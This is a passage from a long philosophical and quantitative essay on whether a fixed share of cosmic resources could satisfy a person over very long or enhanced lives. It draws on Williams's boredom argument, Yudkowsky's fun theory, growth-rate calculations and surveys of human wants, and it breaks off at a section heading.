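An endless supply of problems does not by itself make anyone want a larger mind. A good library already holds more than a person can read in a lifetime, but readers don't usually want larger minds because of it. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky suggests that a mind of fixed size would have plenty to do. It could represent around 2^N problems, where N is the number of bits in the longest one. He says that even if fun space grew only as N², a person would find more in it than she could handle, but she would move on after exploring a tiny fraction because there is a limit to how long she "could bear to spend as a mind of a fixed level".

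That is a claim about what people would want, and the existence of more problems can't establish it. Yudkowsky comes closest to defending it in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), an essay about the Culture, the rich spacefaring society of Iain M. Banks's novels. People there live for about four hundred years among vastly more intelligent machines called Minds, and then choose to die. Yudkowsky thinks they obviously ought to grow into Minds themselves, and he suspects that they choose death partly because they never get any smarter. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fictional. Bored people might also lose the wish to go on living without ever wanting a larger mind.

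A person also needs less mental growth to avoid running out of new problems if fun space expands quickly, so Yudkowsky's optimism about that expansion weakens the case for ever larger shares. Suppose she solves new problems at a steady rate and never repeats one. To live a thousand times as long, she needs a fun space a thousand times as large. That requires an N about 32 times larger if fun space grows as N², but only ten more bits if it doubles with each additional bit.

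But if she wants as much fun as possible, the same assumption leads to the opposite result. In 2002 Yudkowsky considered the worry that each equal gain in fun might take exponentially more computation, which would give the logarithmic curve. He thinks the experience of our species suggests a much better return. If intelligence grew in step with resources, and satisfaction in step with the size of fun space, each extra unit would add more satisfaction than the last, and a fixed share would always fall far short. This probably overstates the problem, because a person can only enjoy what she has time for, so a library of a billion books isn't a thousand times better for her than a library of a million.

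### Better methods instead of larger minds

Some intellectual growth takes no extra resources. Following Antihydra one basic step at a time is tedious, but the arithmetic rules skip many steps at once. When b is 2,000,000, applying the rule for even numbers once replaces about three trillion steps. Dos Santos and colleagues built an AI system to look for such shortcuts, and it found and proved exact arithmetic rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Nobody yet knows whether those machines stop, but anyone with the rules can follow the machines much further on the same computer.

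Ordinary concepts work similarly. Wolfram points out that someone who can think about big cats in general doesn't need to treat every fact about lions and tigers separately. He gives this as a main reason languages manage with perhaps 30,000 common words and don't keep adding more. A person with a fixed share could therefore keep learning for a long time by reorganising what she knows.

Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce what people use. A mathematician whose methods become a thousand times more efficient may attack problems a million times harder. Her better methods would let her stay interested within a fixed share, but she might still want more.

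Ziesche and Yampolskiy also describe ways to have fun that don't require ever harder problems. They distinguish the fun of meeting new information from the fun of processing information in an enjoyable way. A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has the first kind. Euler had the second when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, about 2,000 years after Euclid's. A person whose intelligence never changed could get more of both by living longer. But they cannot prove that fun space is infinite for any human mind, and they think it is almost certainly not infinite for all human minds.

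### Capacities people could have and capacities they miss

People don't want many of the abilities they could have. Bees see ultraviolet light, but few people feel deprived because they can't. We could invent a word for every pattern of clouds, as Wolfram remarks, but we have no need to talk about clouds in that much detail. He says we might regard new concepts as progress that we can choose whether to pursue. He adds that we will eventually meet things our present concepts can't describe. But a person can meet something she doesn't understand and not try to understand it.

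A reader of Nesov's essay objects more broadly that most human philosophies and wisdom traditions value balance and detachment over wanting more. The reply was that people who want less would lose out to people who want more, who would grow and multiply faster. That may correctly predict who would end up with the most where everyone competes freely for resources, but it doesn't show that a contented person would stop being content. A secure fixed share would also protect her from being crowded out.

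A better reply is that people already regret capacities they never got to develop. An adult who never learned to read may feel the loss deeply, even if he lives comfortably. Most parents would refuse a drug that kept their child happy forever with the mind of a five-year-old, even if the child would never complain. So people can lack something without wanting it, and an unenhanced person who is satisfied with her share might be missing a great deal that she can't imagine.

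This reply works best for capacities that are normal among the people around us. Illiteracy is a greater misfortune in a society that relies on writing, and the five-year-old would watch his friends grow up. Hardly anyone grieves over lacking a mind the size of a planet, because nobody has one. That would change in a society where some people had enlarged their minds enormously and could describe what it was like. It would change even more for someone who had already enlarged her mind many times. She would remember how little she had understood before each enlargement, and if her share then ran out, she would have good reason to think she was missing something again.

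## The case that very long lives run out of desires

A person who lives for eons might also stop wanting things. In *The Makropulos Case*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) argued that anyone who lived long enough would end up with no reason to go on. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek. Her father tries an elixir of life on her, and she remains 42 for three hundred years. By then everything bores her, and she can no longer see a difference between singing and silence, so she refuses another dose and dies.

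If Williams is right, a finite share of resources could be enough for anyone, but only in a bleak sense. Elina isn't satisfied, but more resources would be useless to her because she no longer wants anything they could provide.

### Williams's argument

A desire to eat when hungry gives someone no reason to go on living, because she will only be hungry if she is alive. Williams calls such desires conditional. A desire to bring up her child or see the world does give her a reason to stay alive, and Williams calls this kind of desire categorical. Most people have several categorical desires, and they can lose one without losing the will to live.

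The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. Her character limits what she can come to care about in this way.
3. Given enough time, she will exhaust everything within those limits.
4. So if her character stays the same, she will eventually have no reason to go on.
5. If her character changes enough to escape the limits, the later desires will no longer be her own in the sense that matters, so she has no reason now to want that future.

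Aaron Smuts objects that people routinely replace old desires with new ones. Few people at sixty want what they wanted at ten, and we don't usually think they have become someone else. A. G. Gorman (2016) replies in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* that the argument doesn't require a person's desires to stay the same. On Gorman's reading, a person's present interests determine which new ones she can really take up. She may be free to learn Japanese or play tennis without being able to care about either, and she can't simply reason herself into caring. An airline passenger takes an interest in finding her seat only because she wants to get to London, and a hobby adopted purely to avoid boredom would similarly interest someone only as a means to that end.

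This explains how a person could run out of desires even in a world with infinitely many things to do, but it doesn't show that she would. Gorman thinks Williams relies on a general fact about human psychology, but nobody has observed a human anywhere near Elina's age.

The fifth step is also weaker than it looks. In a later essay that Gorman quotes, Williams concedes that a man might regain an interest in a very different future self if he could see the series of changes leading to that self. Someone whose character changed slowly over a million years would live through each change. At each point she could care about the next century, even if her first self would have found her last self baffling.

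### Pleasures that people can repeat

The philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures that people can repeat. Someone who swims the English Channel to prove that she can has little reason to do it again. But she might enjoy good food, music or sex indefinitely, as long as she varied them and spaced them out.

In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Ben Mitchell-Yellin think that Williams's supporters picture life as a large but finite library, which an immortal would eventually finish reading. They reply that people keep writing new novels, and that new diseases keep appearing for doctors to cure. They add that we don't value our friends mainly for what they teach us, so we don't tire of friendship once we have learned what we can from it. They also quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years.

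The water is a poor example because thirst is a conditional desire. It gave Lamont a reason to drink while he was alive, but not a reason to stay alive. Music and friendship are better examples because people do want to live for them.

Gorman defends the library comparison by arguing that boredom comes from a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure. Someone who watches her favourite film hundreds of times may eventually have noticed and thought about everything in it she can care about. She would then be bored by it, even if she still thought it excellent. New films would help only if they differed from the old ones in ways that mattered to her. A musician who had mastered every instrument could likewise invent more, but Gorman doubts that a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would hold her interest.

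However, Gorman thinks some desires might never run out. A painter may want to paint her best picture yet, and will still want to after she succeeds. Someone else may want to do one good deed every day, which would call for different actions as the world changed. But a painter whose abilities never grow may reach a point where her improvements are too small to notice, and good deeds might become hard to find in a society that had already met everybody's needs.

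### Whether repetition is what makes people bored

Elina's boredom might come from her personality more than from her age. Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom from habitual boredom. Situational boredom is caused by something like a dull lecture and ends when the lecture does. Habitual boredom is more like a trait, and someone who has it finds little to interest her anywhere. If Elina's boredom is habitual, another person might live just as long without it. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams has not shown boredom to be unavoidable.

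Psychologists can't yet say who would be safe from boredom in a very long life. Gorelik (2024), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trait Boredom as a Lack of Agency*, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of boredom as a trait and that existing measures of it lack validity. Even a perfect test would only cover people of ordinary ages, so it could miss a tendency too slight to matter in eighty years that would matter in eighty thousand.

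Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin instead distinguish "content-boredom" from "motivation-boredom". A person with content-boredom has no categorical desires left, as Williams feared. A person with motivation-boredom has plenty of projects but can't find the energy to start them, perhaps because she could always start tomorrow. The two philosophers argue that motivation-boredom arises, if at all, only for people whom nothing could kill. Someone immune to ageing and disease could still die in an accident. They cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that such a person would live for 5,775 years on average. If the risk stayed constant, about one person in 33 million would reach the age of 100,000. Backup copies could greatly reduce this risk for minds that run on computers, but some opportunities would still have deadlines, such as seeing the pyramids before they crumble.

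Philosophers differ widely in their predictions about whether they would want to keep living. Thomas Nagel says that, given the choice between dying in a few minutes and living another week in good health, he would choose the week. An essay in *The Philosophers' Magazine* adds that its author would make the same choice every week, which amounts to choosing to live forever. But the author is predicting how he or she would feel after millions of weeks from the experience of a few thousand. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene, 2017) cites A. W. Moore's suggestion that siding with Nagel or with Williams reveals more about a person's temperament than about her evidence.

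Gorman concludes that whether endless life becomes boring depends on the person. Some people could stay interested forever, but nobody has good reason to count on being one of them, because the only way to find out is to live far longer than anyone has. Gorman therefore recommends great caution about taking an elixir of immortality, since it could lead to an eternity of boredom. The risk is much smaller if the elixir wears off, as Elina's did, and people can decide each time whether to take more.

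### How much novelty people need

Yudkowsky, who expects larger minds to keep finding new kinds of fun, agrees with Williams that endless repetition would be terrible. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. But he thinks only some kinds of repetition should bore us. Breathing shouldn't, because it is too basic to vary and supports more interesting activities. Thinking shouldn't either, because it is so general that a person can do it forever without having the same thought twice. He thinks people should look for novelty between these extremes, in the particular things they do and learn.

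Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a conscious chess computer that finds every game new. Then it becomes able to watch its own program and sees the same few routines running at every move. He doesn't expect people who understand their own minds to become bored in this way, partly because they could choose not to be bored by that level of detail. The example also raises a problem for Williams's third step. A scientist who makes a thousand discoveries has done a thousand things or one thing a thousand times, depending on the description, and her character alone may not settle which description should determine whether she gets bored.

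*In Praise of Boredom* also argues that a taste for novelty is a human value that not every rational mind would share. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would search for better methods while searching helped it make more paperclips, then use the best one for as long as it could. Aliens without our kind of boredom might replay the most exciting level of their best video game forever. So long life exhausts desires only in minds that need novelty and can't find enough.

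Some humans may not need much novelty. In a comment on the essay, Robin Hanson points out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and suggests that they buy new cars for status rather than to learn anything. Another reader contrasts people who can play the racing game *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the latest *Final Fantasy*. He proposes giving both groups equal resources. The *Final Fantasy* players would use theirs up at an ever faster rate, while the *Mario Kart* players would enjoy theirs for longer. This seems fair if people are responsible for their own tastes, but it would leave the novelty-seekers with shorter lives.

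In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks how interesting a very long life could be. He favours the explanation that we value interestingness because seeking out new and challenging situations helped our ancestors learn. We now value such situations for themselves, and presumably still would if machines did all the useful learning. But if a year is interesting to the extent that it adds to a person's understanding, the most interesting years come very early. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, Bostrom admits that his lectures probably can't match the interest of the toy xylophone his listeners got when they turned one.

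By this standard, most of us peaked before we could read, yet we still want to live. Adults have other reasons to go on, and Bostrom suggests that a more sophisticated understanding partly makes up for slower progress. He compares a life that has stopped growing to a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns although its rules never change. Whether such a life would be enough depends on whether a person also wants the rules to change. A reviewer on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that Bostrom also asks whether an enormous population would use up the opportunities to be interesting. After reading the book, the reviewer was unsure which kind of interestingness he valued.

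People could also make a limited supply last longer. Bostrom told the interviewer Johnathan Bi that people with very long lives might prefer to spread out the great mysteries instead of learning all the answers at once. If someone can appreciate 10,000 profound discoveries, they will last her 10,000 years at one a year, or a million years at one a century. The supply would still run out eventually, and at one a century she would need something else to enjoy in the other 99 years.

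### Forgetting

A person who forgets her old experiences can have them again as if they were new. Williams imagined a world of immortals "learning nothing and forgetting nothing", but Greene sees no reason why living longer should improve anyone's memory. Experiences feel repetitive because we remember earlier ones. Someone who has forgotten a restaurant can find it fresh and exciting even if she once ate the same meal at the same table.

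Greene therefore suggests that memories should stay fairly accurate for the recent past and fade slowly after that. Suppose a person forgets what she has done after about 300 years, and she has enough interests to fill 500. She could go through her interests in order, start again, and never notice a repetition. Her character wouldn't have to change, so this reply works even if Williams is right that each person can care about only a finite number of things.

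One worry is that the person who starts again would not be the same person. Williams considered lives divided into stages, with a complete loss of memory between them, and objected that the later stages would have too little to do with what a person now wants from survival. Someone who forgets gradually has no such sharp breaks. At 1,000 she remembers being 900, and at 900 she remembered being 800, so a chain of memories connects her to her childhood. On theories of personal identity that require her to remember her childhood directly, she would not have survived. But Greene points out that many philosophers accept weaker conditions, and ordinary adults can't remember being babies.

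Gorman raises two further problems. Memory is selective, and a person may forget last what once mattered most to her. She could also work out that she has probably done everything before. A woman taking up the piano at 50,000 might suspect that she had already mastered it and tired of it several times. Some people would find this futile and others wouldn't mind. The suspicion seems less troubling if she values playing the piano than if she values achieving something new.

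Forgetting also has a drawback that is missing from the restaurant example. To make her old interests fresh, a person might have to forget the people she shared them with, such as her children, and many people would rather be a little bored than do that.

### What this means for shares

These outcomes make different demands on a person's share:

| What happens over a very long life | Resources needed per year | Resources needed in total |
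|---|---|---|
| A fixed character runs out of desires | Limited | Finite |
| She repeats pleasures, or forgets and starts again | Roughly constant | Grows in step with the length of her life |
| Her character changes and she finds new desires | Could rise, fall or stay the same | No limit set by her original character |

The first outcome could take very little energy. Suppose an unenhanced person can care about 10,000 projects and each takes 50 years, for a total of 500,000 years. If she used energy at today's average rate, the Sun would give off enough for her whole life in about a ten-billionth of a second. Even at a million times that rate, it would take only about a ten-thousandth of a second.

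But Williams limits only how many things a person can care about, not how many resources those things require. If one of her 10,000 projects is to rearrange a galaxy, her desires are finite, but her share of resources may still be too small for that project. And if she wants as many descendants as possible, she can never fully satisfy that desire. His third step has to assume that nobody's character includes a desire like that.

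Repetition and forgetting can keep a person interested without increasing the resources she needs each year, though they can't make a finite share last forever. Forgetting can even save resources, because her memory doesn't have to grow as she ages. So someone who only wants her present kind of life to continue could be content with a constant income for as long as her share lasts.

If people's characters change, Williams's limit no longer applies. Their desires could then keep growing, but they need not, because new interests may require fewer resources than old ones, as when a retired racing driver takes up poetry.

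Enhancement makes such changes much more likely. Williams based his argument on having a human character, and someone who has enlarged her mind a thousandfold may no longer have one. The limit he put on desire is therefore least reliable for the people whose desires are most likely to outgrow their shares. Enhancement could also make forgetting harder to accept. Many people would choose better memory as one of their first improvements, and a person who remembered every meal and every piano lesson would have to find new things to enjoy.

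## How long a fixed share lasts at different rates of growth

Suppose a person keeps enlarging her mind, because she runs out of problems at each size or remembers how much she gained from the last enlargement. How long her share of resources lasts depends far more on how her needs grow than on how large the share is. A galaxy could support her for far longer than the universe has existed if her needs rise by the same amount each year, but she would use it up in a few thousand years if they rise by 2% each year.

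### Improving by 2% a year

In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), another of his essays on fun theory, Yudkowsky supposes that a person's life has to get 2% better every year and that its value rises as the cube of her brain's size. Doubling her brain would make her life eight times as good, and her brain has to grow by only about 0.66% a year to make her life 2% better. At that rate, it becomes ten times as large every 350 years. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he concludes that she would run out of matter after about 28,000 years.

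That figure allows for 80 tenfold increases, starting from a brain made of a single atom. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years. She also couldn't have the whole observable universe, because Ord calculates that less than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe are within reach. If 8.3 billion people divided the reachable galaxies equally, each would get about 5 × 10⁶⁸ atoms, enough for about 15,000 years. The whole observable universe contains nearly 200 billion times as many atoms, but it would last her only 4,000 years longer.

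The cube is only a supposition, and the answer depends heavily on it. If value grew in proportion to brain size, an equal share would last about 5,000 years. But value might double with every bit added to the mind, which is about the fastest growth Yudkowsky thinks possible. She could then improve her life by 2% a year by adding one bit every 35 years, and she would never come close to using up her share. So someone can insist that her life improve by a fixed percentage each year without needing her resources to grow by a fixed percentage too, if larger minds are good enough at turning resources into value.

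### Why needs might grow by a percentage

Yudkowsky's first reason for expecting percentage demands is Weber's law, the finding that the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a roughly fixed fraction of it. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 would need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. If people notice improvements in their lives in the same way, each improvement has to be larger than the last to be noticed.

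However, Weber's law describes how people tell weights or sounds apart, and it may not apply to how good a life seems. It also covers only how large a change must be for a person to notice it, not how often a person needs one. Someone content with one noticeable improvement a century could make her share last about a hundred times as long as someone who wanted one every year.

He also points out that larger brains would lay down larger memories. If a brain's yearly growth has to be proportional to its size, the brain grows exponentially. This seems a better reason, but it applies only to people who want to keep all their memories in full detail. Someone who stored a fixed amount each year would need her brain to grow by only a fixed amount, and someone who let old memories fade might not need it to grow at all.

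Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a standard equation for growth that depends on size. He is writing about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but the mathematics also applies to a growing mind. If A is the size of the mind, its growth per year is kAʳ, where k is a constant and r describes how strongly growth depends on size:

- If r is 0, the mind grows by the same amount every year.
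- If r is ½, its size eventually grows as the square of time.
- If r is 1, it grows by the same percentage every year.
- If r is more than 1, it grows ever faster and would become infinite at a finite date.

Ord adds that real processes that start out exponential eventually reach some limit and level off. A person's use of resources would also level off, but her desires might keep rising after that.

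### One share and four kinds of growth

The equal share of 2.4 galaxies per person would contain about 240 billion stars, since *Our Place in a Vast Universe* (2008) gives about 100 billion stars for a typical galaxy. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that 2 × 10²¹ stars are reachable, which also comes to about 240 billion each when divided among 8.3 billion people. If every star had the mass of the Sun and its owner could turn all of that mass into energy, each share would provide about 4 × 10⁵⁸ joules by E = mc².

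She starts by using 10 kilowatts, several times what the average person uses today. Her use then either stays constant or starts to grow at 2% a year and follows one of the patterns above:

| How her energy use grows | Years the share lasts | Years with twice the share | Years with a billionth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁸ |
| By 200 watts every year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
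| As the square of time | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| By 2% every year | 5,283 | 5,318 | 4,236 |

With 2% growth, her use doubles every 35 years, so doubling her share would add only 35 years to her life. She uses half of her 2.4 galaxies in her last 35 years. Cutting the share to a billionth of its size would shorten her life by only a fifth.

The other assumptions hardly affect this result. For example, if she could get energy only by dropping matter into black holes, she would lose about 145 years. But if her needs grew by 1% a year instead of 2%, the share would last about 10,400 years. At 2% growth, she would need a share more than 10⁴⁴ times as large to last that long, which is far more than the observable universe contains.

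If her needs grew even slightly faster than exponentially, no share would last long. With an r of 1.1 and initial growth of 2% a year, her needs would exceed every finite amount within 500 years.

Needs that grow by a fixed amount each year are much easier to meet. Yudkowsky thinks a mind content to add the same number of bits each year could last until the end of the universe on many theories of cosmology, and could even have children who did the same. If the size of each mind and the number of minds both grew by a fixed amount each year, their total use would grow as the square of time. In the example, one person's share could support this growth for more than ten million times the present age of the universe.

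The longest times in the table are upper limits, because matter may not last that long. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, expect ordinary matter to decay eventually, so any mind made of it would have to take another form or die.

### What the speed of light allows

The figure of 5,283 years is too high, because nobody could collect 2.4 galaxies in that time. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and the nearest other large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. At 2% growth, the matter in one star would last the owner nearly 4,000 years. She would then need the other 240 billion stars within about 1,300 years.

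The same problem arises for a whole civilisation. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) reports the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if humanity's energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500. Even light could cross only a small part of the galaxy in that time.

As Sandberg and Manheim point out, a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light can increase its resources at most as the cube of time. After t years, its volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t each year, which is 2% after 150 years, 0.2% after 1,500 and 0.02% after 15,000. Expansion therefore can't keep up with compound growth for long, however much unclaimed space there is. It could keep up for much longer with growth proportional to the square of time.

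Even that has to stop eventually. Our Local Group consists of the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies bound together by gravity. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will cut it off from every other group. Someone who planned to live for 10²⁴ years on a share outside the Local Group would have to move to it, or bring it home, in the first trillionth of her life.

Distance also means that an owner who stays at home can't use everything she owns. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates how far away a colony can be and still exchange messages with its home galaxy. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light could send a signal home only from the first half of the distance it could eventually cover. To get a reply, it would have to stop within the first third.

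The same limit applies to energy beamed home. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so even someone who owned the entire endowment could send the energy from only an eighth of it back to the Milky Way. If her needs were constant, that energy would last an eighth as long as the whole endowment. If they grew by 2% a year, it would run out only about 105 years sooner, though the delays would cause problems long before then.

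### Running faster and waiting for the cold

If each operation takes the same amount of energy at any speed, a faster mind uses up its share in fewer calendar years but gets the same number of subjective years from it. If its needs grow, it also matters whether they grow per calendar year or per subjective year. Yudkowsky's reasons for percentage growth depend on what a person notices and remembers, so they suggest growth per subjective year. At 2%, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would still get 5,283 subjective years from the share in the example, but they would pass in a little over five calendar years. It would use up a star's worth of matter in about four calendar years, before even light could reach the nearest other star, so it could not sustain this growth however large its nominal share.

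If its needs grew by 2% per calendar year instead, perhaps to keep up with an economy growing at that rate, the share would last about 4,900 calendar years, which the mind would experience as 4.9 million years.

However, the energy needed for each operation may fall over time. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is falling as the universe cools. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate that a civilisation that saved its energy for over a trillion years could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computation with it. Minds that run on computers could pause themselves, so the wait might feel like no time at all. Critics reply that a civilisation could already get rid of its waste entropy in other ways, so it might gain far less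 by waiting.

The full gain would give a person with constant needs 10³⁰ times as many subjective years, but it would add only about 3,500 subjective years for a person whose needs grew by 2% per subjective year.

### More value from the same matter

People might also get more value from the same resources. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes Hanson's point that an investment earning 2% a year grows by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years. Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe doesn't contain that many atoms. Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom.

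Hanson has since argued that such growth could not last, at least for people like us. In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines the world economy doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, which multiplies it by about 10²⁰⁰. There are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person with a standard of living 10¹⁴⁰ times higher.

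Hanson rules out the crowd as physically impossible, and he uses a bet to show how good one person's life would have to be. Someone living at subsistence level can choose between today's average standard of living for certain and a roll of 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, she gets the astronomically high standard of living. Otherwise, she stays at subsistence level. If her satisfaction rises as the square root of her standard of living, she should roll the dice. Hanson doesn't believe any experience could be good enough for a human to take that bet.

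The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees in Econlib's *robins atoms* (2009). He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant has a virtual reality machine in which whatever he thinks happens. Caplan asks why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours if he finds virtual reality as good as the real thing. Hanson asks in response whether this person would have given up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine.

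That seems the right question about human desires, and if the answer is no, human satisfaction has something like a ceiling. Someone who insisted on becoming 2% more satisfied every year would eventually be disappointed, whatever she owned. If she started halfway to the ceiling, she would reach it in about 35 years. But Hanson allows that someone might design creatures who would value such experiences enough to take the bet, and an enhanced person might turn herself into such a creature.

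Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that value per atom could conceivably become that high. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a whole year of such seconds. He calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would exceed this total value in 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this shortens the time by only 116 years.

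Karnofsky thinks that anyone who learned how to create so much value would probably get close to the best possible arrangement of matter quickly. If so, a person might have a brief period of enormous improvement followed by a very long plateau. A fixed share would suit her much better than a share designed for 2% growth, if she could accept the plateau.

One reply, *this can go on pt 2 against intuitions about crazy growth*, objects that economic value and happiness don't rise together. Income per head is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, but few Greeks would accept a 50% risk of death to move to the United States. So an economy could grow enormously without anyone having unimaginably good experiences. This is a fair objection to using bets on one's life as a test of economic growth. It also means growth matters less to the person whose share is at stake, since a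 thousand times more wealth might improve her life only a little.

The same essay argues that intuitions about atoms are unreliable, because a single hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits. Vinding considers a related suggestion, that value might depend on how many ways people can arrange matter rather than on how much they have. Even a Go board has more legal positions than the visible universe has atoms. But he notes that people pay for the particular arrangement they get, such as a song or film, and not for all the others the same memory could have held. Rearranging matter also takes energy, which is limited.

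### Whether value has a maximum

Sandberg and Manheim argue that any value people can create or affect must be finite. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The accelerating expansion of space limits how much matter and energy people can ever reach.
2. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information, so it has a finite number of distinguishable states.
3. To prefer one state to another, a being has to compare them somehow, and this is a physical process with limits of its own.
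4. The best possible state can therefore be only finitely many steps better than the worst, and no being could make use of an infinite value when choosing between them.

Someone might object that she values one good infinitely more than another, and would not, for example, give up a human life for any number of bananas. They reply that a large finite value has the same effect if nobody can ever have more than M of anything. She can give a banana a value of 1 and a life a value of M + 1, so that one life outweighs all the bananas she could ever have. In their formula for three goods, the weight of the most important good should be (M + 1)², not M² + 1, but the argument works with this correction.

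They also calculate how slowly value would grow even on generous assumptions. Suppose people could turn the whole mass of the Milky Way into human beings at once, and each produced a million dollars' worth of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of everything humanity will produce at today's rate, this is an annual return of 0.08%. If each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%.

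Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that the argument relies on current physics. A reader in the discussion *the upper limit of value* puts the chance that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinities above 0.1%. Multiplying even a small chance by an infinite value gives an infinite expected value. But new physics would help someone with a fixed share only if it let her get more out of that share.

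A finite maximum on a person's satisfaction doesn't by itself make the endowment easier to divide, because one person might need all of it to reach her maximum. Reaching the maximum could also take so long that it makes no practical difference. Sandberg and Manheim note that each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number that a mind can store. If a person's satisfaction were a number in memory, and she stored one bit on each of the 5 × 10⁶⁸ atoms in an equal share, her satisfaction could grow by 2% a year for about 10⁷⁰ years.

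Yudkowsky considers a brain that records pleasure as a 64-bit number. Starting from 1, the number could rise by 10% a year for nearly 7,500 years before it needed more bits. He doesn't know whether a larger number would feel any better to the person. If it would, a tiny share could meet even an exponentially growing demand for pleasure. If greater pleasure also takes proportionally more computation, the same demand would use up 2.4 galaxies in about 1,100 years.

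## What is known about how human wants respond to wealth, age and time

How long a fixed share lasts depends mostly on how its owner's needs grow, and every growth rate used so far has been an assumption. Psychologists and economists have measured how people's wants change with income and, to a lesser extent, with age and the time they expect to have left. This is the closest evidence available, but none of the people studied had enhanced minds or had lived much longer than a century. Their wealth also covers a narrow range. One of the most detailed studies of income and happiness compares household incomes from about $15,000 to $625,000 a year, a 42-fold range. By comparison, an equal share of the starlight within reach would be more than 10³³ times the energy an average person now uses.

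### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money they would want in it. Participants chose between hypothetical lotteries whose prizes rose tenfold at each step from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world (Bain, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, 2022). The chances of winning were equal, so someone with unlimited wants should always choose the top prize.

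When people in different countries were asked how much money they would want in their ideal life, only a minority in each country, from 8% to 39%, chose the largest amount offered. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Giving everyone alive $10 million would take more than 700 years of world output at today's level, but that is a trivial part of what a share of the resources in the cosmos could provide.

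These answers don't quite show whether people's desires are satiable. A person might turn down $100 billion to avoid the attention, responsibility or requests for money, and still have plenty of unmet wants. Some who chose the top prize may have wanted little of it for themselves. Bain reports that people who chose it were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they did not rank helping others higher among their values.

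Even the top prize of $100 billion is small compared with what a much larger economy could produce. The Sun gives off about 30 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If output rose in step with energy use, a civilisation that captured all of it could produce $100 billion for everyone alive today in under ten seconds. Because the prizes stop at $100 billion, the survey can't distinguish someone who would stop at a trillion dollars from someone who would never stop. The prizes also buy only what is on sale today. A person who would be content with $10 million now might want far more if she could spend it on another thousand years of life or a brain twice the size.

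Some economists replied that earlier work by Richard Easterlin had shown wants to be insatiable. Easterlin used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991 and asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more of the goods than they had. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

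Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, says that Easterlin relied on selective parts of the data, such as one age group in one year. Reviewers objected to the new analysis because its list of ten goods can't include everything people might want. Bain calls this a double standard, since Easterlin used the same list. That defence is fair as a reply to Easterlin, but the list is still a problem for judging whether desires are satiable. A person who owns nine of the ten goods can want at most one more of them, so rich people would seem to have few unfulfilled wants even if they wanted things that aren't on the list, such as yachts.

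On the same survey's more general questions, only about half the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. The proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain connects the rise with cuts in public services, which left people more dependent on their own money. Whatever the cause, the rise suggests that the desire for wealth can change noticeably within a generation without a change in human biology.

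### Whether happiness keeps rising with income

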